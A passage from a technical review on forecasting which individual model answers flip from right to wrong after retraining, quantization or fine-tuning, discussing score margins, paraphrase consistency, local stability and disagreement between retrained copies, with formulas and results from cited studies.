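Khan and Tiwari also retrained a model after removing 8 of its 28 layers. The removal alone changed 2.5% of its decisions on familiar kinds of questions. Two passes over the original training data raised the shortened model's accuracy from 87.6% to 89.6%, but it then differed from the full model on 7.0% of decisions. Even when they trained it to imitate the full model, it differed on 5.8%. Some of these changes were corrections, but retraining also changed answers that removing the layers had not changed.

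Retraining calls for a more general formula, in which the update moves each answer $i$ by an average amount $\mu_i$ with its own spread $\sigma_i$:

$$P_i(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m_i + \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The average is over repeated versions of the same update, for example with different seeds. If the old model's margin on an answer is 3 and the spread is 1, an average shift of −2 raises the chance of a flip from 0.1% to 16%. With the same margin, an average shift of +2 makes a flip almost impossible.

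Quantization often shifts margins with little consistent direction. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two language models that fill in many tokens at once. Tokens with a margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to a coin toss. A bell curve fitted to the data matched the observed flip rates to within an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise found that standard compression methods disturb margins in much the same way as random changes that move the model's probabilities equally far.

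Harsh rounding can still lower margins on average. Khan and Tiwari estimated an average loss of 1.23 at 3 bits, with a spread of 2.47. With these values, an answer with a margin of 3 would flip about 24% of the time, compared with 11% if there were no average loss. Some of this loss would occur even if the rounding favored no option, because the margin compares an answer with its strongest rival, and noise can make any rival the strongest.

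Fine-tuning shifts scores in a deliberate direction, since each step raises the probability of particular outputs. A change of architecture can also shift scores systematically, as Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) found with image classifiers in *ELODI*. They trained 256 copies of the network ResNet-18 with different seeds. For each image they examined, the scores across copies roughly followed a bell curve with its own center and spread.

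Averaging the scores of several copies reduces the random part of the change but leaves any systematic shift in place. Negative flips almost disappeared when Zhao and colleagues compared the averaged scores of two large groups of ResNet-18 copies. When the second group used the larger ResNet-50, the flips leveled off above zero as the groups grew. With eight copies in each group, 1.95% of images still flipped from right to wrong, compared with 4.30% for single models. Some of the remaining flips may be random, but the leveling off suggests that others come from the new architecture.

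In a smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues, with only two dog breeds, negative flips occurred both near the boundary between the breeds and far from it. The distant ones flipped because their scores had changed a lot. A few large changes can cause such flips even if most changes are small. Suppose an update changes scores with a spread of 1 for 95% of answers and a spread of 5 for the other 5%. Answers with a margin of 0.5 flip 32% of the time, compared with 31% if every answer had a spread of 1. But answers with a margin of 3 flip 1.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, and nine in ten of those flips come from the small group with the larger spread.

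The size of the change in an individual answer's margin can be hard to predict. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked the margins of individual facts over repeated fine-tuning runs. For the facts where their simplest forecast failed, the actual spread was a median of 14.6 times the predicted spread.

Retraining also moves related answers together. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe a model that was taught that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Such correlations can leave the average number of flips unchanged while making the number in any single update much harder to predict. If 100 answers each have a margin of σ, the simple formula predicts an average of 16 flips. If the changes are independent,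 about 95% of updates will flip between 9 and 23 answers. If all 100 answers receive the same change, 16% of updates will flip all of them and the rest will flip none.

A wide margin offers less protection than the simple formula suggests because of the direction, uneven size and correlation of the changes. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had answered correctly under every prompt they tried, so probably few of them had thin margins. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of other known facts and new ones. Accuracy on the tested facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy ended at 96% when the training set contained no new facts, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The loss was larger when the new facts overlapped more with what the model already knew, and the old margin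 gives no information about that overlap. Sheng and Lu tested confidence and other signals on real version updates and found none that worked for every pair of models.

### Overconfidence

A model can become more confident without its answers becoming more stable. In the earlier four-option example, the model's confidence was 55%. If training multiplies all four scores by three, the confidence rises to 77% and the margin grows from 0.4 to 1.2. But if the next update also changes the scores by three times as much, the ratio of margin to σ stays the same, and so does the chance of a flip. Comparing raw margins across models is therefore misleading. Shewale and colleagues instead compare σ with the spread of each model's margins. In one family of reward models, the ratio of σ to that spread fell from 0.34 for the smallest model to 0.10 for the largest.

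Confidence can also fall sharply while the answers stay the same. When Khan and Tiwari removed the top seven layers of their model, its average confidence dropped from 92% to 35%, but only 1.0% of its decisions changed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change an output's confidence score without changing the output, and that the number of fine-tuning examples affected how well the scores separated good outputs from bad ones. A cutoff such as 70% that works for one model may therefore fail for its successor.

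Better calibration would not solve this problem. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration helps a user decide whether to trust an answer today, but it does not measure how strongly the next training set will favor a different answer.

### Long answers

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which has one margin, a long answer has a margin at every token. In *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version gave nearly identical probabilities for most tokens. But at a few points in a sentence, the top two tokens were almost tied, so a small rounding error there could change the rest of the text.

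Small margins can account for nearly all flips in individual tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed text in batches of 32 and one at a time. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all steps had such a small gap. At the overall rate of 0.19% per step, a 300-token answer would have a 43% chance of changing somewhere if steps were independent.

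There is no obvious way to reduce these margins to one number. The smallest margin in the answer may belong to a choice between two synonyms, where a change does no harm. The margin of the final number in a calculation may be very wide, but only because the model has already written out the steps. If retraining changes an early step, the model completes a different calculation, and the old margin no longer applies.

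Dutta and colleagues found many more flips on GSM8K, where models work through math problems in several steps, than on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. Flip rates were 12% to 30% for GSM8K with two of the quantization methods and 2% to 4% for TriviaQA. The math problems were also harder, so answer length is probably not the only reason for the difference.

### Training for wider margins

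If thin margins cause flips, widening them should prevent some. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tested this on flips caused by the small errors that batching introduces. The method adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the gap between the model's top two tokens is below a target. On GSM8K, it reduced token changes by 35% and cut the share of answers with any difference from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The penalty applies whether or not the top token is correct, so it can increase the model's confidence in wrong tokens.

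An earlier version of the penalty was meant to push the correct token above its strongest competitor, but it often raised a correct token from a low rank to just below the top one, which created a new near-tie. The median gap fell from 1.125 to 0.625.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, applied the idea to actual retraining. Their old image classifier knows half of the categories in a dataset, and the new one has to learn all of them. The new categories crowd the old ones and narrow their margins. To counter this, the method adds a constant $k$ to the score of every new category during training. The loss for an image of category $y$ is

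$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y+\Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+\Delta_i}}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is $k$ for new categories and 0 for old ones. An image from an old category must then beat the new categories by an extra $k$ to reach the same loss. After training, the method removes the constant, which leaves the old categories with wider margins against the new ones.

The new categories lose their initial advantage at that point, so the model would tend to miss them. To limit this, the method also trains the model to imitate both the old model and a separate model trained on all the categories. It gives extra weight to images that the imitated model classifies correctly.

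| Test | Negative flips, ordinary retraining | Negative flips, margin-preserving training | Share of the rate expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 14.0% | 9.3% | 52% → 41% |
| ImageNet | 9.2% | 6.1% | 43% → 33% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained network | 7.1% | 3.3% | 42% → 24% |

Negative flips fell by about a third in the first two tests and by just over half in the third, where Ricci and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Part of the reduction came from better accuracy on the old categories. On ImageNet, the error rate for those categories fell from 28.4% to 24.7%, while the error rate over all categories stayed at about 33%. Adjusted for accuracy, the reductions are 22%, 23% and 42% (last column).

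Adding the constant without any imitation lowered negative flips on ImageNet from 9.2% to 7.7% but raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%. The second imitated model's contribution is less clear, because the results Ricci and colleagues give for imitation without the constant are identical to those they list for Yan and colleagues' earlier method, which imitates only the old model.

The evidence that wider margins caused the improvement is also indirect. Ricci and colleagues show the margins only in plots of a simplified classifier on the ten-category dataset CIFAR-10, and do not report how margins changed for the images that flipped. The constant needs tuning, and they used 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet. It widens margins only between old and new categories, so it does not directly prevent flips from one old category to another. Applying it to a language model would be harder,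 because new facts usually consist of the same tokens as old ones, so there is no separate set of scores to adjust.

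## Inconsistency under paraphrase and repeated sampling

Anyone can ask a model a question repeatedly, in the same words or different ones, and count how often the answer changes. This is possible even for long answers, which have no single margin, and for commercial models, whose scores users often can't see. If an answer already depends on the question's wording, retraining may well change it too.

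### Why rewording might predict retraining

A paraphrase changes the model's input and retraining changes its weights, and either can move the margin far enough to flip an answer. The two kinds of change are most alike in the first layer of a network, which in its simplest form multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the result by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $\Delta$ changes the result by $\Delta x$. If $W\delta = \Delta x$, the rest of the network receives the same values in both cases.

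If paraphrasing and retraining both shifted margins according to the same bell curve, an answer would fail about as often on paraphrases as in retraining runs, and paraphrasing would only measure the margin indirectly. Paraphrasing adds information when the original wording is unusually favorable. If an answer has a margin of 2 on the test question but averages only 0.5 over ten other wordings, the larger margin makes the answer look safer than it may be.

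When the answer is a single token, repeated sampling adds no information beyond the model's confidence. At a temperature of 1, an option with a probability of 55% comes up in about 55 of 100 draws. Sampling is more useful for long answers, because it shows how often different chains of reasoning reach the same result, regardless of which synonyms they use.

The mathematical link between inputs and weights runs mainly in one direction. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) derives a bound from the first layer. In simplified form, for a network with output $f$, it is

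$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

where the two gradients measure how steeply the output changes with the input and with the first layer's weights. If small changes to these weights hardly affect the output, small changes to the input can't affect it much either. A paraphrase test relies on the reverse, which does not follow. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) gives a counterexample with three networks of different sizes that draw the same boundary between categories. They are equally robust to changes in the input, but the larger networks are much more robust to worst-case changes in the weights.

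Retraining also pushes many answers in the same direction, which paraphrasing may not do. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, as it learns new facts. The model recalled 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning, but its accuracy on them then collapsed. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update kept that accuracy close to its original level, while removing a random direction made no difference. The losses therefore came largely from one shared push toward the new answers. Such a push can change an old answer even if the model gave it correctly under every paraphrase before retraining.

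Inconsistency can also be harmless. OLMo 2 initially got 54 of the 422 old facts wrong, but for 47 of these it ranked the right answer above every other candidate answer and failed only because it ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Early fine-tuning made answers in general more likely, and every old fact that became correct at that stage was one of the 47. Answers that fail under some wordings for this reason may become more stable with training.

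### Running the probe

The tester first writes several paraphrases of each question and checks that the original answer is still correct for each one. The wording has to vary, because near-copies make every answer look stable, but a change in meaning makes good answers look unstable. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) compared several models as paraphrasers on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.7% of the time, but only 5% of its paraphrases were highly diverse. Qwen2.5-3B produced highly diverse paraphrases 74% of the time, but kept the meaning only 65% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 balanced the two better, with 96% of its paraphrases keeping the meaning and 55% highly diverse.

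The next step is to collect several answers to each wording, including the original, and measure how well they agree. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines three measures:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across paraphrases.
- The prediction flip rate is the share of initially correct answers for which the majority answer across paraphrases is wrong. A matching rate covers initially wrong answers that become right.
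- The non-determinism rate is the share of questions that produce at least two different answers across the paraphrases.

The mismatch and non-determinism rates don't require an answer key. But the non-determinism rate depends heavily on the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing an answer, the chance that at least one changes it is 23% with five paraphrases and 64% with 20.

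Finally, the tester has to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question ten times each and gets 7, 5, 6, 8 and 4 right. On another question it gets 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0 right. Both have a pass rate of 60%, but only the second clearly depends on the wording. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of correct answers under wording $j$, with $J$ wordings and $n$ answers to each, an estimate of the variance due to wording is

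$$V_{\text{wording}} = \text{Var}_j(\hat p_j) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n-1}$$

The second term is the variance that sampling alone would produce. The formula gives 0.025 − 0.024 = 0.001 for the first question and 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 for the second. With only one answer per wording, the two questions would often look alike.

Even perfect agreement across samples can be misleading when a question is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short Python problems with incomplete descriptions. Depending on the model and the test, all ten sampled programs behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of these problems. The models consistently followed one interpretation of an ambiguous task, and a new version could follow another just as consistently.

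### How common inconsistency is

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the prompts of eight standard tests by adding typos, padding or extra context, or by paraphrasing. They required each change to leave the correct answer the same and to keep all the information needed to find it, and 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information. They then divided the variance in right and wrong answers into two parts:

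$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ reflects differences in difficulty between items, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects changes in correctness across versions of the same item. An item the model answers correctly in every version adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$, while one it answers correctly in half of them contributes 0.25 to the average over items.

Prompt changes accounted for about half of the total variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so these shares also include any sampling noise.

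Paraphrases lowered accuracy less than typos and other changes to individual words did. The worst kind of paraphrase lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the worst word-level change lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points. These averages can understate how many answers flipped, because flips from wrong to correct offset flips from correct to wrong. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made some questions clearer than the originals.

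Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but caused wrong answers, and tested them on questions the target model had originally answered correctly. Across three datasets, GPT-5 answered 6% to 10% of these questions wrongly when given a single paraphrase, and 15% to 26% wrongly on at least one of five paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 35% to 48% and 71% to 87%. Ordinary rewording would probably produce lower rates. A yes/no label for inconsistency makes a poor risk score when it applies to as many as 87% of correct answers, because it hardly narrows the search. The share of paraphrases that cause a wrong answer would be more informative.

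Retraining can change consistency as well as correctness. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per run. Choi then tested the models with ten other versions of the instruction and calculated the standard deviation of the ten average scores.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
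|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording. Neither fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model showed a statistically reliable change in sensitivity, but the difference between the two versions was reliable. On a product-search task, the 8B model's sensitivity rose after fine-tuning when Choi let it write its answer, but not when the test compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels. Since Choi measured variation in average scores, these results don't show which individual answers became more or less stable.

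### Facts sorted by consistency

An earlier experiment addressed more directly which answers survive retraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how consistently Google's PaLM 2-S recalled them before fine-tuning. They asked each question in the same words with ten different prompts, each containing four random examples of similar questions with answers. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

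| Category | Definition | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sample right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answers | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from a single category or on the natural mixture, always with the same number of examples. They tested each copy on separate facts twice, first at early stopping, the point of best accuracy on a development set (after about five to ten passes through the data), and again after 50 passes. The table gives both test accuracies.

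| Fine-tuned on | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% | 14.1% → 14.8% |
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 9.0% → 8.5% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 12.1% → 12.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 8.6% → 17.2% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 6.5% → 12.2% |

The HighlyKnown column gives a direct estimate of negative flips, because the model originally got all of these facts right. With the natural mixture, it got 2.0% of them wrong at early stopping and 4.5% wrong after 50 passes. The model originally got the WeaklyKnown facts wrong under greedy decoding, so they can't be negative flips. It got the MaybeKnown facts right with some prompts and wrong with others, and the averages combine its losses and gains on them.

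Consistency predicted durability when the update was mild. On the natural mixture, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 3% of its early-stopping level, compared with 9% for MaybeKnown facts. But when all the training facts were Unknown, it fell by 42% for HighlyKnown facts and only 31% for MaybeKnown ones. Training on WeaklyKnown facts produced the same reversal, with falls of 23% for HighlyKnown facts and 6% for MaybeKnown ones. These results show that consistent answers can flip in large numbers, but they don't prove that consistent answers were more fragile, because gains may have offset some losses among the MaybeKnown facts. The facts lost in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues were also HighlyKnown.

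In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether repeated sampling predicts which correct answers a model will lose. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the identifiers that the Gene Ontology, a biology database, gives to its terms. The original model got 43 of the tested terms right, and 24 of these became wrong at some point during 20 passes of training. Before fine-tuning, they had sampled 50 answers per term at a temperature of 1 and recorded whether the right identifier appeared.

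This score did not predict which terms the model would lose. Its hazard ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the rate of loss, was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 4.65, so the data are compatible with a strong effect in either direction. The test was also poorly suited to terms the model already got right, because at least one of 50 samples will nearly always be correct for them. Being in the training set had a much clearer effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.10. The sampling score did predict which new identifiers the model learned fastest.

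In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tried to make facts more robust by teaching them in many forms. They taught Qwen3-4B one invented fact, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled, and then ten more in sequence. For each fact, they trained the model on either the same sentence repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including restatements and questions. They repeated this with 24 different first facts and measured accuracy on new questions about each one.

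| How the model learned the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training on varied examples of the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points, while training on varied examples of the original fact itself changed accuracy by −2.4 points (confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). In other comparisons, varied examples had made the model better at using a fact right after learning it, but here they did not help it retain the fact. O'Neill and colleagues didn't use each fact's consistency to predict its loss, and recently taught facts may behave differently from those learned in original training. Still, the result suggests that later training can affect retention far more than how many forms of a question the model can already handle.

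### Local stability

The strongest evidence for the idea comes from retraining that differs only by chance. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied language models that classify rows of a table, such as credit applications, after a program turns each row into text. Instead of paraphrasing the text, they added small random changes to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the altered inputs, the local stability is

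$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|f(x)-f(x_i)\right|$$

The first term is the average confidence near the input, and the second is a penalty for variation. Suppose the model answers two inputs with the same plain confidence, 0.90. If four altered versions of the first input give 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90, the average is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.025, so the stability is 0.875. If four altered versions of the second give 0.90, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.35, the average is 0.65 and the penalty is 0.275, so the stability is 0.375.

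Hamman and colleagues computed this score from one fine-tuned model, using 30 altered inputs per row. They fine-tuned 40 copies of BigScience's T0 model with different seeds and measured how often pairs of copies disagreed on each row. For comparison, they tested dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's weights. For models fine-tuned on 128 examples, the table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each score and the disagreement, where 1 is a perfect match.

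| Dataset | Confidence | Dropout | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Local stability was much better than confidence on four datasets, slightly better on Diabetes and slightly worse on German Credit. But the correlations cover right and wrong predictions together, so they don't measure how well the score predicts negative flips. Small changes to an embedding also may not correspond to any real paraphrase. On Adult, scoring the test rows took 19 minutes, compared with 456 minutes to train 100 models.

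On a larger set of hospital records, 20% of predictions had high confidence but low stability. Hamman and colleagues didn't measure how many of those predictions would change under retraining, because retraining 40 models on that dataset would have taken over five days.

They also prove a guarantee about an ideal target function $\bar f$, which the fine-tuned models approximate:

$$\Pr\left(\bar f(x) \ge S(x)-\epsilon\right) \ge 1-e^{-k\epsilon^2/32}$$

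The proof assumes that the fine-tuned models' predictions average out to the target at every input. It also assumes that a model's outputs and slopes stay close to the target's near the input, and that neither function curves too sharply. The allowance $\epsilon$ must exceed a minimum that grows with these differences. The first assumption rules out a systematic shift away from the target, which new training material can cause. Hamman and colleagues say they offer no guarantee for large changes in the training data.

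The guarantee is also weak at the sample size they used. With 30 altered inputs and an allowance of 0.5, the guaranteed probability is only 21%. Guaranteeing 95% certainty with an allowance of 0.2 would take about 2,400 altered inputs, even if the model met all the other conditions. The measured correlations are therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantee.

### The missing test

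No published study appears to have tested whether inconsistency under paraphrase predicts negative flips in individual answers with confidence held fixed. Sheng and Lu did not evaluate semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether inconsistency predicts flips after real model updates in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They checked 60 requirements for tasks such as travel advice, including whether an answer was easy to skim. When a prompt left a requirement out, the rate at which the model met it varied more than twice as much across prompts. The rate was also almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% after an update. This links the two kinds of instability across groups of requirements, but models also met unstated requirements less often to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show that consistency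 helps predict drops once the initial success rate is known.

Holding confidence fixed is necessary because confidence alone predicts some forgetting. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this for 50,000 training examples after fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on chemistry text. The lower a response's probability under the base model, the more that probability fell. Inconsistent answers usually have lower confidence, so they could flip more often even if sensitivity to wording had no separate effect.

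A direct test could take questions the old model answers correctly with 90% to 95% confidence and split them into two groups by how often the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased. If 5% of the consistent answers and 10% of the inconsistent ones flip, the test needs about 435 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could instead adapt Sheng and Lu's method, which fits one prediction formula with confidence alone and another with an added signal, then compares their AUROC on held-out answers. Sheng and Lu use the new model's confidence as the baseline, so a forecast made before retraining would have to use the old model's.

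Either version of the test needs the usual controls for sampling noise, as well as a fixed prompt for counting flips. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, updating from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a grading rubric.

Consistency should be tested as a predictor under more than one kind of retraining. Hamman and colleagues' results suggest that it should help predict which answers flip between reruns that differ only in their seed, while Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that it may help much less after long training on unfamiliar facts. Testing the same answers under both conditions would show how much its predictive value depends on the kind of retraining.

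## Disagreement between retrained copies and dependence on training examples

The most direct way to forecast which answers will flip is to retrain the model and look. Suppose developers train many copies with the same recipe and vary only what would vary anyway, such as the seed or the sample of training data. Let $p(x)$ be the share of copies that get item $x$ right. This is a pass probability, except that the chance comes from training and not from how the model picks its tokens. If the old and new models are two independent copies, the old one is right and the new one wrong with probability

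$$p(x)\,(1-p(x))$$

Once the old model is known to be right, the remaining risk is simply $1-p(x)$.

If $e$ is the average error rate, the average of this product over all items is

$$\overline{p(1-p)} = e(1-e) - \text{Var}(p)$$

The first term is the flip rate expected from independent errors. The second depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. If every item had a 90% chance of passing, 9% of items would flip from right to wrong. If 90% of items always passed and 10% always failed, accuracy would be the same but no items would flip.

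In practice, developers can train only a few copies, which give a rough estimate of $p(x)$. If an answer has a 90% pass probability, one extra copy has a 10% chance of failing and showing that the answer can flip. The chance that at least one copy fails is 41% with five extra copies and 65% with ten.

### A baseline from the error rate

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that churn, the rate at which copies disagree, equals the error rate on average if the copies are well calibrated as a group. In a task with two classes, for example, good calibration means that the first class is correct for 70% of the items on which 70% of copies choose it.

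The proof groups items by the share $q$ of copies that choose the first class. Two copies disagree on an item in such a group with probability $2q(1-q)$. A single copy is wrong when it chooses the first class and the second is correct, or the reverse. With calibration, the first class is correct on a share $q$ of the group's items, so the probability of an error is $q(1-q)+(1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$. For $q = 0.7$, both figures are 42%. Since the disagreement and error rates are equal for every value of $q$, they are equal over the whole test.

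When two copies disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right, and it is equally likely to be the old one or the new one. Negative flips therefore make up $e/2$ of all items, or

$$\frac{e}{2(1-e)}$$

of the old model's correct answers. At an error rate of 10%, this baseline is 5.6%, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, provides an indirect check. If copies make their errors on different items independently, the variance of their test scores is the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of items $n$, where $p$ is the probability that a copy answers an item correctly. If the copies are also calibrated, this equals $e/(2n)$, where $e$ is their error rate. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of splitting CIFAR-10's ten categories into two groups,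 and it explained 99.6% of the differences in variance between tasks. With 10,000 items and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.22 points, although any one copy gets about 500 items right that another gets wrong.

Errors on different images were also close to independent. Across 60,000 runs on the original ten categories, 36.2% of networks got one image right and 60.7% got another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Flips between such reruns don't come in large groups, so their total number is fairly predictable.

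Jordan found two exceptions. The first was fine-tuning the language model BERT-large, where some of the 1,000 runs were much worse overall than others. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. The second was testing on data unlike the training data. The accuracy of ImageNet networks barely varied between runs on ordinary photos but varied several times as much on sketches. Seeds can likewise matter more on tests designed to expose reliance on shallow cues.

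With more than two classes, two copies can disagree and both be wrong, so a smaller share of disagreements are negative flips. A bound in Jordan's paper implies that, for calibrated copies on a task with $k$ classes, negative flips make up between $e/k$ and $e/2$ of all items.

### When copies agree on wrong answers

Copies of real models can disagree much less often than this baseline. The two copies of ResNet-152 described earlier were each wrong on 21.7% of images but disagreed on only 10.4%. The chemistry models in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, by Prastalo and Jablonka, show a similar gap. These small networks make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain. Each copy learned from a bootstrap, a sample of the same size as the training set, drawn from it at random with replacement. A bootstrap therefore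 repeats some training examples and leaves out about 37% of the training set.

Across nine datasets, two retrained copies differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but gave different answers on 8.0% to 21.8% of test items. The table compares four of these datasets with CIFAR-10 networks trained by Jiang and colleagues.

| Test | What differs between copies | Error rate | Churn |
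|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training images (no overlap) | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | Bootstrap | 16.2% | 8.5% |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | Bootstrap | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| AMES (DNA damage) | Bootstrap | 22.1% | 15.2% |
| MOF-thermal (heat stability) | Bootstrap | 28.2% | 21.8% |

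Churn was below the error rate on all nine chemistry datasets. On BBBP, the baseline predicts that 9.7% of correct answers will flip, but the measured churn implies only about 5.1%.

The difference comes from errors that the copies share. In a two-class task, the error rate minus the churn is the average of

$$(1-p)(1-2p)$$

which is positive only for items that most copies get wrong. A molecule that every copy gets wrong adds to the error rate but not to the churn. The gap on BBBP is 7.7 points, and no molecule can contribute more than 1 to the average. At least 7.7% of the test molecules must therefore be ones that most copies get wrong. Calibrated copies would have fewer of these unanimous mistakes.

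Retrained copies could make the same errors for several reasons. Some labels may be wrong, or the features may leave out the part of a molecule's structure that matters. The copies can also learn the same quirks of the training set because their data overlap. Any two bootstrap samples have about 40% of the original examples in common. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, copies trained on entirely separate images disagreed more than copies trained on the same images.

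Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration gets worse as copies disagree more, even on data like the training data. They also point out that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, although the method is meant to estimate errors without them. This matters less for predicting negative flips, because a developer needs labels anyway to know which old answers are correct. With labels, the developer can count the share of copies that get each item right and use the formula only as a rough guide to how many flips to expect.

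Averages over a whole test can also hide large differences between groups of items. On BBBP, where 78% of the molecules can enter the brain, churn was 6.4% for those molecules and 15.7% for the rest.

### Ranking answers by risk

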